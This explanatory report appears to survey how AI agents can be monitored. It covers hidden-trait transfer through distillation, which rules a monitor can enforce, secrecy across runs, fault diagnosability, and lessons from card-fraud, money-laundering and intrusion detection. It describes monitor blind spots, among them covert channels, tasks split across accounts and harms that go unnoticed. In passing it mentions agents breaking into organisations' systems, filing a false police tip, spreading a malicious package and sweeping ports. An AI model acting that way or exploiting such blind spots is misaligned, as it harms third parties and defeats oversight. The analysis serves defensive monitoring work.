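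To defend against subliminal learning, developers have to look at where training data came from. They can record which model generated each dataset, what that model was built from and what instructions it had, and then avoid training a student on the output of a suspect model built from the same starting model. Deleting words from the data is a poor substitute for these records. When Madl removed a company's name from the training signal, the student's probability of producing it still rose to 40% on average. Four audits also failed to detect a learned tendency to agree with users, and Madl concludes that the best hope for behaviours like this is to control the teacher and the training process.

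Records of where data came from should also cover how it was selected. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used uniformly random numbers with no teacher and changed a model's stated favourite animal by leaving selected numbers out of the training signal. Their results are preliminary, but a file accurately labelled "random numbers" would still have changed the model.

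Developers can also examine the student's parameters. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, train copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher and look for a change that all the copies share. The skills taught should vary between datasets, but a hidden trait should change the parameters in much the same way each time. The method recovered animal preferences without the researchers specifying what to look for, and removing the shared change suppressed those preferences with little loss of ability. However, the method always returns some change, even when there is no hidden trait. To find out what the change means, a person has to amplify it and read what the model starts to write about.

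## What a record of behaviour can and cannot prove

Even a complete and accurate record of what an agent did leaves some questions about the agent open. Computer scientists worked out which ones by studying ordinary programs, long before language models had access to tools. They treat a system's behaviour as a sequence of steps called a run. A run can be short, like one agent session, or endless, like that of a server that never shuts down.

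### Rules that a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches one run of a program and can only stop it. Firewalls and the access checks in an operating system work this way. Before each step, the monitor compares the run so far with the rule, then either allows the step or ends the run. It has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done with other inputs. Claude Code's auto mode is close to this design, but it blocks a single action and lets the agent try another. Schneider found that allowing this kind of response does not make more rules enforceable.

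Take the rule that an agent must never send a message after reading a secret file. The monitor has to remember only whether the agent has read the file. Before that it allows everything, and afterwards it stops the run at the first attempt to send. A rule like this is called a safety property, a much narrower idea than the safety of AI. A run that breaks the rule does so at a definite point, and nothing that happens later can repair it:

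$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall \tau : \; \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \notin P$$

Here σ is a run, *P* is the set of runs that the rule allows, σ<sub>≤*i*</sub> is the first *i* steps of σ, and τ is any continuation. If a run breaks the rule, it does so within a finite number of steps, and no continuation can undo the violation.

Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. The monitor evaluates each run on its own, so whether a run follows the rule cannot depend on other runs. The program might halt at any moment, so the monitor cannot allow an unacceptable partial run just because later steps might correct it. The monitor must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps, or it would never stop the run. Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property.

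The rule "every request is eventually answered" does not meet them. However long a customer has waited, the agent could still answer at the next step, so no finite record proves that it has broken the rule. Stopping the agent would only guarantee that the answer never comes. The rule is a liveness property, meaning that any finite run could still go on to satisfy it. In Schneider's commercial example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has been paid from doing anything except deliver, but the seller can still do nothing. Bowen Alpern and Schneider had earlier proved that every rule about single runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "answer every request exactly once" combines never answering a request twice with eventually answering it.

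A monitor that enforces the rule about messages protects the secret only if it recognises every way of sending a message. Schneider warns that some of these ways may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An agent could copy the file to a public folder, or signal its contents by opening and closing another file, as in Lampson's example. Neither would count as sending a message unless whoever wrote the rule had thought of it.

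### Deadlines and partial control

Replacing "eventually" with a deadline makes it possible for a finite record to show that an agent broke a rule. If an agent keeps a database role that it needed only for the customer deletion, no finite record can refute the claim that it will eventually give the role up. But a monitor with a clock and a list of current roles can check whether it does so within an hour. The deadline is somewhat arbitrary, and giving the role up after 61 minutes breaks the rule even if the delay did no harm.

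A monitor that can detect a missed deadline may still be unable to prevent it, because it cannot stop time. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) builds this limit into the theory by separating the actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe. In one example, a rule forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The monitor can enforce this rule because it can block the logins, even though it cannot block the failure or the ticks of the clock.

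Another of their rules requires a delivery within three time units of each request. If three ticks pass after a request without a delivery, the system has not yet broken the rule. A fourth tick makes the delivery late, and the monitor can only report the violation because it cannot block a tick. Basin and colleagues proved that a rule is enforceable only if every violation results from an action the monitor can block. A computer must also be able to decide whether a partial run is acceptable, and the rule must allow a run in which nothing happens.

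Monitors that can do more than stop a program can enforce more rules. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can hold actions back and carry them out later, while letting the program continue as if the actions had happened. Such a monitor can enforce the rule that any run that takes an action must eventually perform an audit, which is a liveness property. The monitor holds back every action until the audit happens, so a run that never performs the audit changes nothing.

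Databases use a similar method for transactions, and a company could apply it to the customer deletion. The agent would mark 6,200 records for deletion, and the database would remove them only after the agent had compared them with the orders table.

Holding actions back does not work for every liveness property. Ligatti and colleagues consider the rule that a program must eventually close everything it opens. Suppose a program opens file 2 before closing file 1, opens file 3 before closing file 2, and so on forever. It eventually closes every file, so it follows the rule, but at least one file is always open after the start. A monitor that waited until no file was open would hold back the program's actions forever.

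The monitor also cannot hold back an e-mail if the program needs a reply to continue, because only the recipient can write that reply. Agents often depend on such replies.

*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) classifies actions by whether a monitor can add them to a run and whether it can block them. The clock tick example in this table comes from Basin and colleagues.

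| Kind of action | Can the monitor add it? | Can the monitor block it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Yes | Yes | Opening a file |
| Insertable | Yes | No | An extra delay before a request |
| Suppressible | No | Yes | Sending an e-mail |
| Observable | No | No | A tick of the clock |

The same action can fall into different rows for different monitors. A payment gateway can refuse an agent's payment, but a program that reads the bank's records the next morning can only observe it.

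### Secrecy depends on more than one run

The rule against sending messages after reading a secret file is stricter than most companies need. It would stop an agent that has read the merger plans from sending even a lunch order. The company wants outsiders to learn nothing about the plans from anything the agent does, but nobody can check this by looking at one run.

Consider three small programs that each read a secret number and print 0 or 1:

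| Program | What it prints | Secret 2 | Secret 3 | Secret 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 if the secret is even, 1 if it is odd | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 if the secret is 7, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the secret is 2, all three programs print 0, and the record of that run does not show whether the output depended on the secret. A second run with the secret changed to 3 shows that program B's output does, but it does not distinguish A, which reveals nothing, from C, which reveals whether the secret is 7. Different outputs prove that the secret matters, provided that nothing else changed, but matching outputs prove nothing about untried secrets. To rule out dependence by testing alone, a tester would have to try every possible secret, which is feasible for the 10,000 four-digit PINs but not for 256-bit keys.

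Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, use that name for rules about the whole set of runs a system can produce. One of the best known is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. It requires that the commands of users with access to secrets make no difference to what other users observe. A related rule, observational determinism, compares pairs of runs:

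$$\forall t, t' \in T : \quad t[0] =_L t'[0] \;\Rightarrow\; t \approx_L t'$$

*T* is the set of all the system's runs, and *t*[0] is the state in which run *t* begins. The subscript *L* refers to a user with low clearance, who cannot see the secrets. If two runs look the same to this user at the start, they must look the same throughout. Program B breaks this rule with secrets 2 and 3.

Other rules take more than two runs to break. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into *k* shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. If three sessions each publish a different one of three shares, together they reveal the secret, though no single session does. This resembles the harmful tasks that attackers divide among accounts. Clarkson and Schneider proved that if *k* finite runs are always enough to show that a system breaks a rule, then the rule can be restated as an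 ordinary safety property of *k* copies of the system running side by side. For program B, a tester could run one copy with secret 2 and another with secret 3, and treat the first difference between their outputs as a forbidden step.

When runs come one after another, the monitor has to store evidence from earlier ones. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) shows that the amount depends on the rule. If every run must have the same output, the monitor can store the first run and compare the rest with it. If runs with the same input must have the same output, it has to keep the output for every input it has seen. *Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that saves space by storing the shared beginnings of runs only once. When the tool finds a violation, it returns the conflicting runs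 so that an investigator can examine them.

Some secrecy rules require a matching run to exist. For example, a rule for a messaging app might require every run to have a counterpart with the same public output and an empty address book. If the monitor has not seen the counterpart, the rule may still hold, because the counterpart could occur later. Finkbeiner and colleagues report that most rules of this form are impossible to monitor when the number of future runs is unlimited.

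Comparing an agent's runs is harder than comparing those of programs A, B and C. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even if the secret has no influence. A tester can fix the random choices, where the software allows it, or repeat each version many times and compare how often each action occurs. Anthropic took the second approach in its experiments with the Mythos 5 transcript. Such tests need a copy of the environment, because testing whether a payment amount depends on a secret could otherwise require a hundred real payments.

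### When blocking an action reveals the secret

A monitor that blocks actions can cause a leak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that unpredictably prints 0, 1 or a secret bit. It can print either 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a secrecy rule that considers only which outputs are possible. Without the first two options, the system always prints the secret. Removing possible runs can never make a system break a safety property, but it makes this system break the secrecy rule.

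Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties*, point out that an attacker can learn something just from seeing a system stop. A monitor that halts an agent whenever it is about to mention a merger would reveal to an outside observer that there is a merger. They therefore designed monitors that correct the output and keep the system running. Their method works for suitable rules when a fixed number of runs proceed in parallel. They proved that the general problem is undecidable when sessions follow one another without limit, which means that no algorithm can solve every case. They offer methods for simpler versions, such as guaranteeing only that the rest of the current session is correct.

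Knowing how a program works can settle some questions that observing it cannot. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) showed that it is generally infeasible to monitor such rules from observed runs alone, and added an analysis of the program while it runs. Anyone who reads the code of programs A and C can see that only C depends on the secret. The harness around an agent is ordinary code too. If an analysis proves that neither the harness nor any tool ever passes the secret to the model, then nothing the model writes can depend on it. If the model has already read the secret, proving that its output doesn't depend on it would be much harder.

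### Faults that leave no distinguishing sign

In 1995, Meera Sampath and colleagues set out a standard theory of how to detect faults inside a machine from the outside. The observer has a complete model of what the machine can do but sees only some of its events, and the fault is among the hidden ones. A system is called diagnosable if the observer can report every fault within some fixed delay and never report one that has not occurred.

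Cassez (2009), in *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms*, gives the condition in terms of what the observer sees. Detection within a delay of Δ steps is possible exactly when:

$$\mathrm{Obs}(F_{\Delta}) \cap \mathrm{Obs}(N) = \varnothing$$

*F*<sub>Δ</sub> is the set of runs that have continued for at least Δ steps after a fault, *N* is the set of fault-free runs, and Obs gives the observations that each run produces. An observer can reliably tell runs in *F*<sub>Δ</sub> from runs in *N* only if no run in one set produces the same observations as a run in the other. If two such runs did, any method would give the same answer for both and be wrong about one of them. If no such pair exists, the observer can report a fault whenever the observations match a run in *F*<sub>Δ</sub>.

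This can fail for the agent that saves a copy of the customer records before deleting them. The new storage folder is private in one history, but in the other it inherits a setting that makes it public.

| Step | Harmless history | Harmful history | Transcript in both histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent creates a folder | The agent creates a folder | Folder created |
| 2 | The folder is private | The folder is public | No entry |
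| 3 | The agent saves the copy | The agent saves the copy | Copy saved |
| 4 | No stranger can open it | A stranger downloads it | No entry |
| 5 | The agent reports success | The agent reports success | Backup complete |

The agent could work for another thousand steps without its transcript showing which of the two histories happened. A sensor that reads the folder's permissions after step 2 would record "private" in one history and "public" in the other. The company would learn about the fault before the agent saved anything in the folder.

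Waiting longer for a fault to show helps only up to a bound, which Cassez gives as 2*n*² steps for a system with *n* possible states. If a system with ten states does not always reveal a fault within 200 steps, it will not always reveal one within any longer fixed delay.

Timing can sometimes distinguish two histories that contain the same visible events. Cassez describes a machine that emits a signal *a* and later a signal *b*. In a fault-free run, *b* follows *a* within three time units. If a fault can occur only after more than three units, a later *b* proves that a fault occurred. A log without times would contain *a* and then *b* in both cases, so adding timestamps would make the fault detectable. But if the fault can occur after just over two units, it might occur at 2.5 and *b* might follow at 2.7. A fault-free run can also produce *b* at 2.7, so even a perfect clock could not distinguish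 the two runs.

Real observations may also arrive late, as when a company has to ask its storage provider for an access log. Wang, Baldi and colleagues extend the condition for diagnosis to such cases in *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations*.

### Which limits a better sensor removes

The permission sensor works because the folder was either private or public, and only a record of which was missing. The same is true of whether Claude's targets in Anthropic's exercises were real. Better instruments can remove this kind of uncertainty, but someone has to decide what to measure, often before the event. A sensor installed today cannot show who could open the folder last month unless the storage provider kept a history of the folder's settings.

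A sensor cannot record an answer that the agent has not yet given, so the company needs to set a deadline. It also cannot record what the agent would have done with a different secret, so the company needs a second run or an analysis of the program. If a monitor can observe an action but not block it, more accurate observation does not give it control over that action.

These theorems are about certainty, but a company can often act without it. A single ambiguous pair of histories makes a system undiagnosable, even if the pair is extremely rare and every other fault is obvious. An observer can also infer a secret from many outputs when no single output reveals it. Suppose the system that prints 0, 1 or the secret bit picks each option a third of the time. It prints 1 two-thirds of the time if the secret is 1, and one-third of the time if the secret is 0. After 50 runs with the same secret,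 an observer who guessed that the secret was the more common output would be right about 99% of the time.

Statistical analysis cannot detect a fault when the observations are equally likely with and without it. Here ε is zero in Hu and Wang's bound on monitors of single pieces of text. A company might know that one backup folder in a thousand is public, but it cannot use the transcripts to identify that folder if they do not differ between public and private folders.

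Some rules are about averages. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a service whose mean response time over all its runs must be under one second. A finite set of slow runs can give a customer good reason to complain, but it can't prove that the service breaks this rule, because enough fast runs could still bring the mean down.

The theorems also assume that someone can state the rule precisely. "Never send the police a false statement" has the form of a safety property, since the violation happens when the agent submits the tip, but a monitor can enforce it only if it can determine whether the statement is false. "Never delete an active customer" is also a safety property, but a monitor that used the agent's definition of "active" would have approved all 6,200 deletions.

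## Payment fraud and money laundering

Banks that issue payment cards routinely act without the certainty those theorems concern. A bank has a few milliseconds to check an online purchase, and it may not learn for weeks whether the buyer had stolen the card details. It often finds out when the cardholder disputes an unfamiliar charge on a statement. Banks must also look for money laundering, which is harder to find because few people complain about it.

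### From a payment to a verdict

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe a system modelled on their industrial partner's. Before a purchase goes through, the system checks the balance and the card's status, and applies simple rules that refuse the most blatant frauds. These rules use only the details of the payment, because there is no time to look up the cardholder's history.

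Most fraud detection starts after the bank has authorised the payment. Programs compare the payment with the cardholder's earlier spending, including the usual amounts and where the last purchase was made. In an illustrative rule (the real ones are confidential), a payment made less than an hour after one on another continent gets a fraud score of 0.95. A statistical model trained on past payments also estimates the probability of fraud. Investigators then phone the owners of the most suspicious cards and block any card that a thief has used. By then at least one fraudulent payment has gone through, so blocking the card mainly prevents further fraud.

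Their answers reach the model the same day, but they cover only a small fraction of payments. Disputes arrive later, after cardholders have checked their statements and the bank has done the paperwork. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, such as a month, the bank counts it as genuine. A fraudulent payment can therefore become an example of honest spending if the cardholder never reads the statement.

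Suppose thieves find a new method that the model does not recognise, and it causes 20 losses a day. If labels arrive 45 days late, the bank suffers 900 losses before it confirms the first. If the bank also counts undisputed payments as genuine after 30 days, then by day 45 it has trained its model on about 300 of these frauds labelled as genuine. A longer waiting period would avoid the false labels, but the model would learn from older data while thieves and shoppers keep changing their habits.

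### Bias from checking only alerts

An investigator's phone call could expose the new method on the first day, after 20 losses instead of 900. But investigators call only about payments with high scores, and the model may give all 20 frauds low scores. A model trained only on the investigators' answers improves only at judging the payments it already flags, a problem statisticians call sample selection bias.

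Dal Pozzolo and colleagues train one classifier on the investigators' recent answers and another on the older payments whose labels have since arrived. They then combine the two estimates:

$$P(\text{fraud} \mid x) = \alpha\, P_F(\text{fraud} \mid x) + (1-\alpha)\, P_D(\text{fraud} \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the description of a payment, *P<sub>F</sub>* is the estimate from the feedback classifier, *P<sub>D</sub>* is the estimate from the delayed classifier, and α sets their relative weight. With α at 0.5, the value used in the experiments, a payment that scores 0.9 on one classifier and 0.5 on the other gets a combined score of 0.7. In a single classifier trained on all the data, the many older payments would have outweighed the few recent answers.

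They tested the method on 21.8 million real online purchases by European cardholders from September 2013 to January 2014, and another 54.8 million from August 2014 to May 2015. About 0.2% were fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived after seven days. The table gives daily averages.

| What the classifier learned from | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked, 2013–14 | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked, 2014–15 | AUROC over all payments, 2014–15 |
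|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback and delayed labels, trained separately | 35 | 37 | 0.94 |
| Feedback only | 32 | 32 | 0.87 |
| Every payment of the past week, with immediate labels (an unrealistic ideal) | 25 | 30 | 0.96 |
| Feedback and delayed labels, mixed together | 22 | 25 | 0.91 |
| Delayed labels only | 21 | 25 | 0.94 |

In the later period, the combined method found 37 stolen cards a day and the mixed one found 25, with the same number of phone calls. The second row shows the effect of the bias. A classifier trained only on feedback was good at choosing which 100 cards to check but the worst at ranking payments in general.

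The combined method even beat the ideal classifier at choosing cards. The comparison is a little unfair, because the ideal classifier learned from one week of payments, while the combined method learned from 15 days of feedback and eight days of delayed labels. Still, the result suggests that a few labels on very suspicious payments can help an investigator more than a complete set of labels on ordinary ones.

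When the researchers lengthened the delay to 15 days and used 30 days of feedback, the combined method found 38 cards per 100 in both periods, compared with 24 for delayed labels alone. Fresh feedback can apparently make up for slower disputes, although the researchers did not test a delay as long as 45 days. Because the test relies on the bank's records, it presumably also counts a fraud as genuine if neither the bank nor the cardholder noticed it.

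A standard correction for selection bias failed here. It gives extra weight to the kinds of payment that investigators seldom check. If they check half the payments of one kind and 1% of another, each checked payment of the second kind counts 50 times as much. But investigators check payments because they look fraudulent, so the correction gave the least weight to the most likely frauds. With the correction, the feedback classifier found 26 stolen cards per 100 in the later period, compared with 32 without it.

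Checking some payments at random would remove the bias, but it is a slow way to find a rare fraud. The later dataset contains about 185,000 payments a day. If 20 of them used the new method, 100 random checks a day would find one about every three months, by which time the disputes would have arrived. But if all 20 frauds were among 2,000 payments to shops that the cardholder had never used before, 100 random checks a day within that group would find about one a day.

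Dal Pozzolo and colleagues doubt that investigators would cooperate, because every call about a probably genuine payment leaves less time for suspicious ones. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) nevertheless includes the choice of which payments to check in the system's design. Banks can also shorten the delay by sending cardholders a message after every payment, so that they can dispute it within minutes instead of weeks.

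### Deposits below the reporting threshold

Money laundering means moving the proceeds of crime through accounts and businesses until they appear lawful. To help detect it, US banks must report large cash transactions to the Treasury. The threshold was still $10,000 in June 2026 (House Financial Services Committee, 2026). Under federal rules, a bank must add up all the cash it knows was deposited by or for one person on one business day, and report the total if it is above $10,000. Three $4,000 deposits by one person at different branches on a Tuesday therefore require a report.

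Someone who wants to avoid the report can spread the deposits over several days or banks. This is called structuring, or smurfing when it involves many people or accounts. Each deposit looks lawful on its own, but US law makes it a crime to divide cash to avoid the report, even if the money was honestly earned.

Suppose two launderers each have $45,000 in cash and deposit $9,000 a day from Monday to Friday. One uses a single bank and the other uses five. A shopkeeper takes in $9,000 a day in cash sales and deposits it every evening.

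| Records examined | Launderer with one bank | Launderer with five banks | Shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deposit | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| One bank, one day | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| One bank, one week | $45,000 | $9,000 | $45,000 |
| All banks, one week | $45,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 |

None of the three triggers a cash report, because the total that counts toward the legal threshold resets every business day. A bank that adds up the whole week will notice the first launderer, but only someone with records from all five banks can notice the second. Neither total is enough to tell the launderers from the shopkeeper, which takes evidence from outside the payment records, such as the shop's accounts or a visit to the shop.

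Banks must also file a separate report when they suspect a crime, which is how a series of $9,000 deposits could reach the authorities. According to the committee's letter, as reported by the law firm Orrick (2026), US financial institutions filed about 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million reports of suspected crimes in 2025. The letter also cites a 2024 government audit that found law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of cash reports.

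Figures like these have prompted a campaign for a higher threshold. ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a Senate bill that would raise it to $30,000. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the head of the Treasury's financial crime unit said officials might act, though a pending rule proposal left the threshold unchanged. By September, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), the Treasury was considering both higher thresholds and allowances for customers whom a bank has known for years. A $30,000 threshold would spare banks much paperwork, but it would also let the launderer with one bank deposit the whole $45,000 over two days instead of five, leaving a much fainter pattern.

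### Looking across banks

The launderer who uses five banks has the same advantage as an attacker who splits a task among many AI accounts. Two projects by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, measured how much a shared view of payments would help. Both used synthetic data, because no real dataset covers a whole payment network and labels every crime in it.

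BIS's *Project Aurora* (2023) simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses, with accounts at 29 institutions in six countries. The researchers planted two types of laundering in the data. In one, money spreads from a single account through layers of others, leaving a small cut at each layer, and gathers again at the end. The other begins with cash deposits below the reporting threshold. They then ran the same detection programs on payments from one institution, on those from one country and on those from all six countries.

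A bank in the middle of such a scheme might hold one account that receives a payment and sends on slightly less, as many honest accounts do. With everyone's payments, a program can follow the money as it spreads out and comes back together. The best performer, a graph neural network, which is a model that uses data on who pays whom, found about 80% of the launderers when it had the payments of all six countries. Fixed rules of the kind banks commonly use found at most 25% when each institution worked alone. Compared with those rules, most of the learning models trained on labelled examples also cut false alarms, by about 40% within single institutions and about 75% when they had a whole country's payments.

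BIS's *Project Aurora* webpage summarises the gain as detecting up to three times as much laundering. Only part of that gain comes from seeing payments across institutions. Even within single institutions, machine-learning models found more than twice as many launderers as the rules did, so a bank could get much of the improvement by replacing its rules. The test also favoured the models, because one of their inputs measured how close a customer's payments came to the reporting threshold, the data had no gaps, and the laundering patterns did not change.

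BIS's *Project Hertha*, a later study with the Bank of England, gives a more cautious estimate because it compares the shared view with banks that already use a good model. It simulated a year of UK retail payments, with 308 million transactions among 1.8 million accounts at eight artificial banks. To make the payments realistic, the team trained a generative model on anonymised bank records, then added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, based on published reports and experts' advice.

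In Hertha, the operator of the payment system, which passes payments between banks, had the wider view but received only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and coded identifiers for the two accounts. Each bank knew much more about its own customers, including payments they made by other methods, but nothing about accounts at other banks. Every monitor had to flag 1% of accounts.

| Illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's scores |
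|---|---|---|---|
| Types of scheme in the training data | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All schemes | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The combination found 12% more illicit accounts than the banks did alone, or five more in every hundred. The gain was larger for new types of scheme. Detection accuracy doubled for some schemes that spread over many accounts and banks. The operator added little against schemes that used few accounts and a mixture of cash and other payments. It would have had no record of the launderers' $9,000 cash deposits, only of any transfers that followed.

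Giving the operator's score to the bank's own model as one more input worked better than taking the higher of the bank's and the operator's scores for every account. The bank's model could learn from past investigations which kinds of scheme the operator was good at finding. Without labeled past cases to learn from, the operator's model could only look for unusual accounts, and it found 6% of the illicit ones instead of 39%.

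### Innocent customers and uncounted crimes

In Hertha, about 1% of accounts were illicit and each monitor flagged 1% of accounts, so a monitor that found 49% of the illicit accounts was wrong about roughly half the accounts it flagged. In a country with 60 million accounts and the same rate of laundering, the same monitor would flag about 300,000 innocent accounts. Existing systems are probably worse, since BIS cites reports that as many as 95% of the alerts at many banks are false. False alerts are so common partly because laundering is rare, and intrusion detection has the same problem.

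A mistaken fraud alert usually leads to a phone call and perhaps a new card, but a mistaken suspicion of laundering can lead a bank to close the customer's account. Banks risk penalties for missing a crime, so they tend to report too much and to drop customers who seem risky, according to BIS. Card fraud investigators can ask the customer whether a payment was genuine, but laundering investigators have to avoid tipping off a possible criminal. An innocent customer may therefore never find out why the account was closed and has little chance to correct the mistake. The bank, in turn, doesn't get a label that could have improved its model.

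Sharing records among banks would expose the finances of millions of innocent people, and the law often forbids it. *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, describes legal and privacy constraints as a frequent obstacle to research in this field. Aurora tried homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer analyse data without decrypting them. The encrypted payments were too large for the team to use this method fully, so it combined the method with random noise added to the records, which can make detection less accurate. The team also tried training a shared model while keeping each institution's records in place, but a model trained this way is less able to find networks that cross institutions. Hertha's results are encouraging because the operator used no names or addresses, but a list of who pays whom, with dates and amounts, can still be very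 revealing.

Nobody knows how much laundering goes undetected. BIS puts the total at between $2 trillion and $5 trillion a year and the amount seized at less than 1% of that. This ratio doesn't measure recall, because the authorities may detect a scheme without recovering the money, and the total is a rough estimate. Aurora and Hertha could report recall only because their designers had simulated every crime and knew where each one was. Their percentages measure how well the models find schemes that experts had thought to simulate. Aurora's second phase is meant to include trials with real payments, but those could only show how many additional cases investigators confirm, and the total would remain unknown.

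### Agents whose victims get no statement

Methods for detecting card fraud should carry over well to AI agents that spend money, because each purchase is recorded in a ledger and charged to someone. Disputes would be harder to settle, though, because a user who gave an agent a card may disagree with the seller or the developer about what the agent was supposed to buy, whereas the owner of a stolen card knows that the thief's purchases were unauthorised.

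Many other agent harms resemble laundering more than card fraud. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report had not noticed that Claude had broken into their systems, and the Philadelphia police left the false tip among their spam. If Anthropic had treated 30 days of silence as proof that an action was harmless, it would have labelled these cases as good behaviour and perhaps trained a monitor on them. Banks can accept that rule for cards because a statement lists every charge and the cardholder stands to lose money, but people affected by an agent get no such list.

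Sometimes a company can notify the people affected. In the customer deletion, it could mark the 6,200 records as inactive, write to the customers and wait a week before deleting anything. If one in ten of the 410 telephone customers replied, the company would have 41 complaints before it deleted any records. This works only when the company knows whom to write to, and it did not in the case of the security firms that installed the malicious package from Mythos 5.

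Developers who rely on human review also face the bias from checking only alerts. Anthropic's 52 test cases for its auto-mode classifier, for example, were all actions that a person had already noticed. To find actions that nobody has noticed, staff could sample permitted actions of the kinds where a missed error would be harmful, such as permanent deletions or messages to public authorities, much as a bank might sample payments to unfamiliar shops. Staff should also record these checks separately from complaints that arrive later. In the card data, a method that mixed the two kinds of label missed about a third of the stolen cards that the combined method found.

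Developers can plant harms in test environments, as BIS planted launderers, and count how many the monitor finds. This measures the monitor's recall for the planted harms, but not for harms the developers didn't think of.

The rule for adding up deposits can also be applied to agents. A company that counts an agent's nightly deletions has to keep the total running for the whole task, because a count that restarted every day, like the bank's, would never reach the approval limit. The company's job is easier than the bank's in one respect, because it can stop the deletions when the total gets too high, whatever the agent intended. A prosecutor must prove that a customer divided the cash to avoid the report, and the shopkeeper is innocent if he had another reason.

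## Intrusion detection: from single events to histories

Like the launderer who deposits $9,000 a day, an attacker on a computer network can break a job into steps that each look ordinary. Researchers have worked on detecting intruders automatically since about 1980, and *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the two main methods. Signature detection searches for patterns listed in advance, such as the traces of a known exploit. Anomaly detection learns what is usual for a user or machine and flags whatever departs from it. Either method can judge a single event, but one failed connection or one new file rarely shows whether an intrusion is under way, so researchers looked for ways to judge events together.

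### Adding up failed connections

Before breaking into a network, attackers often scan it, trying one address after another until they find a server they can exploit. A single failed connection is weak evidence of a scan, because a legitimate visitor may have followed an old link. Early detectors therefore counted connection attempts. Snort, for example, flagged any outside machine that contacted five addresses within 60 seconds. An attacker could avoid the alarm by scanning more slowly, and a search engine's crawler could set it off.

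Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, replaced the count with a test that weighs every attempt. In the traffic logs of two research laboratories, they noticed that ordinary visitors mostly reach the servers they ask for, while scanners mostly fail because they are guessing. After each attempt to reach a new address, the test updates a likelihood ratio:

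$$\Lambda = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(Y_i \mid \text{scanner})}{P(Y_i \mid \text{normal})}$$

*Y<sub>i</sub>* is the outcome of attempt *i*, either success or failure. Suppose normal machines succeed 80% of the time and scanners 20%. A failure is then four times as likely from a scanner (0.8 / 0.2), so it multiplies the ratio by 4. A success multiplies it by 1/4. The test stops when the ratio reaches one of two thresholds:

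$$\Lambda \ge \frac{\beta}{\alpha} = \frac{0.99}{0.01} = 99 \;\;(\text{scanner}), \qquad \Lambda \le \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha} = \frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 0.01 \;\;(\text{normal})$$

Here β is the share of scanners the operator wants to catch and α is the acceptable share of false alarms. Three failures in a row bring the ratio to 64 and a fourth brings it to 256, so the test flags the machine at the fourth. Four successes in a row clear it. While the ratio is between the two thresholds, the test continues collecting evidence.

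Taking logarithms turns the product into a running sum, which makes it easy to estimate how long a scanner lasts. The numerator below is the average value of the sum when the test ends, and the denominator is the average amount that each of the scanner's attempts adds:

$$E[N] \approx \frac{0.99 \ln 99 - 0.01 \ln 99}{0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} + 0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}} = \frac{4.503}{0.832} \approx 5.4$$

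The formula slightly underestimates the number because it ignores how far the jump from 64 to 256 overshoots the threshold. An exact count gives 6.6. Nearly all of the real scanners' attempts failed, a higher rate than the model assumes, and the test usually caught them after four or five attempts. The table compares the test with two existing detectors on a day's traffic at the larger laboratory, excluding known worms. Bro, which both laboratories already used, flagged a machine after 20 addresses.

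| Detector | Scanners flagged | Flags that were correct | Average addresses contacted before the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential test | 96.0% | 96.3% | 4.1 |
| Bro | 15.0% | 100% | 21.4 |
| Snort | 12.6% | 61.5% | 14.1 |

The comparison favours the sequential test. Nobody knew which machines were scanning, so Jung and colleagues counted an unlabelled machine as a suspect if it had failed to connect to more than 80% of the addresses it tried. The test measures much the same thing, and they concede that the argument is "nearly circular".

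Speed mattered because the laboratory blocked scanners automatically. Its staff reported that when blocking failed, an attacker usually broke into a machine within hours, compared with days or weeks otherwise. At OpenAI in June 2026, a tool detected the agents' port sweep, but staff let the run continue.

### When the difference is small

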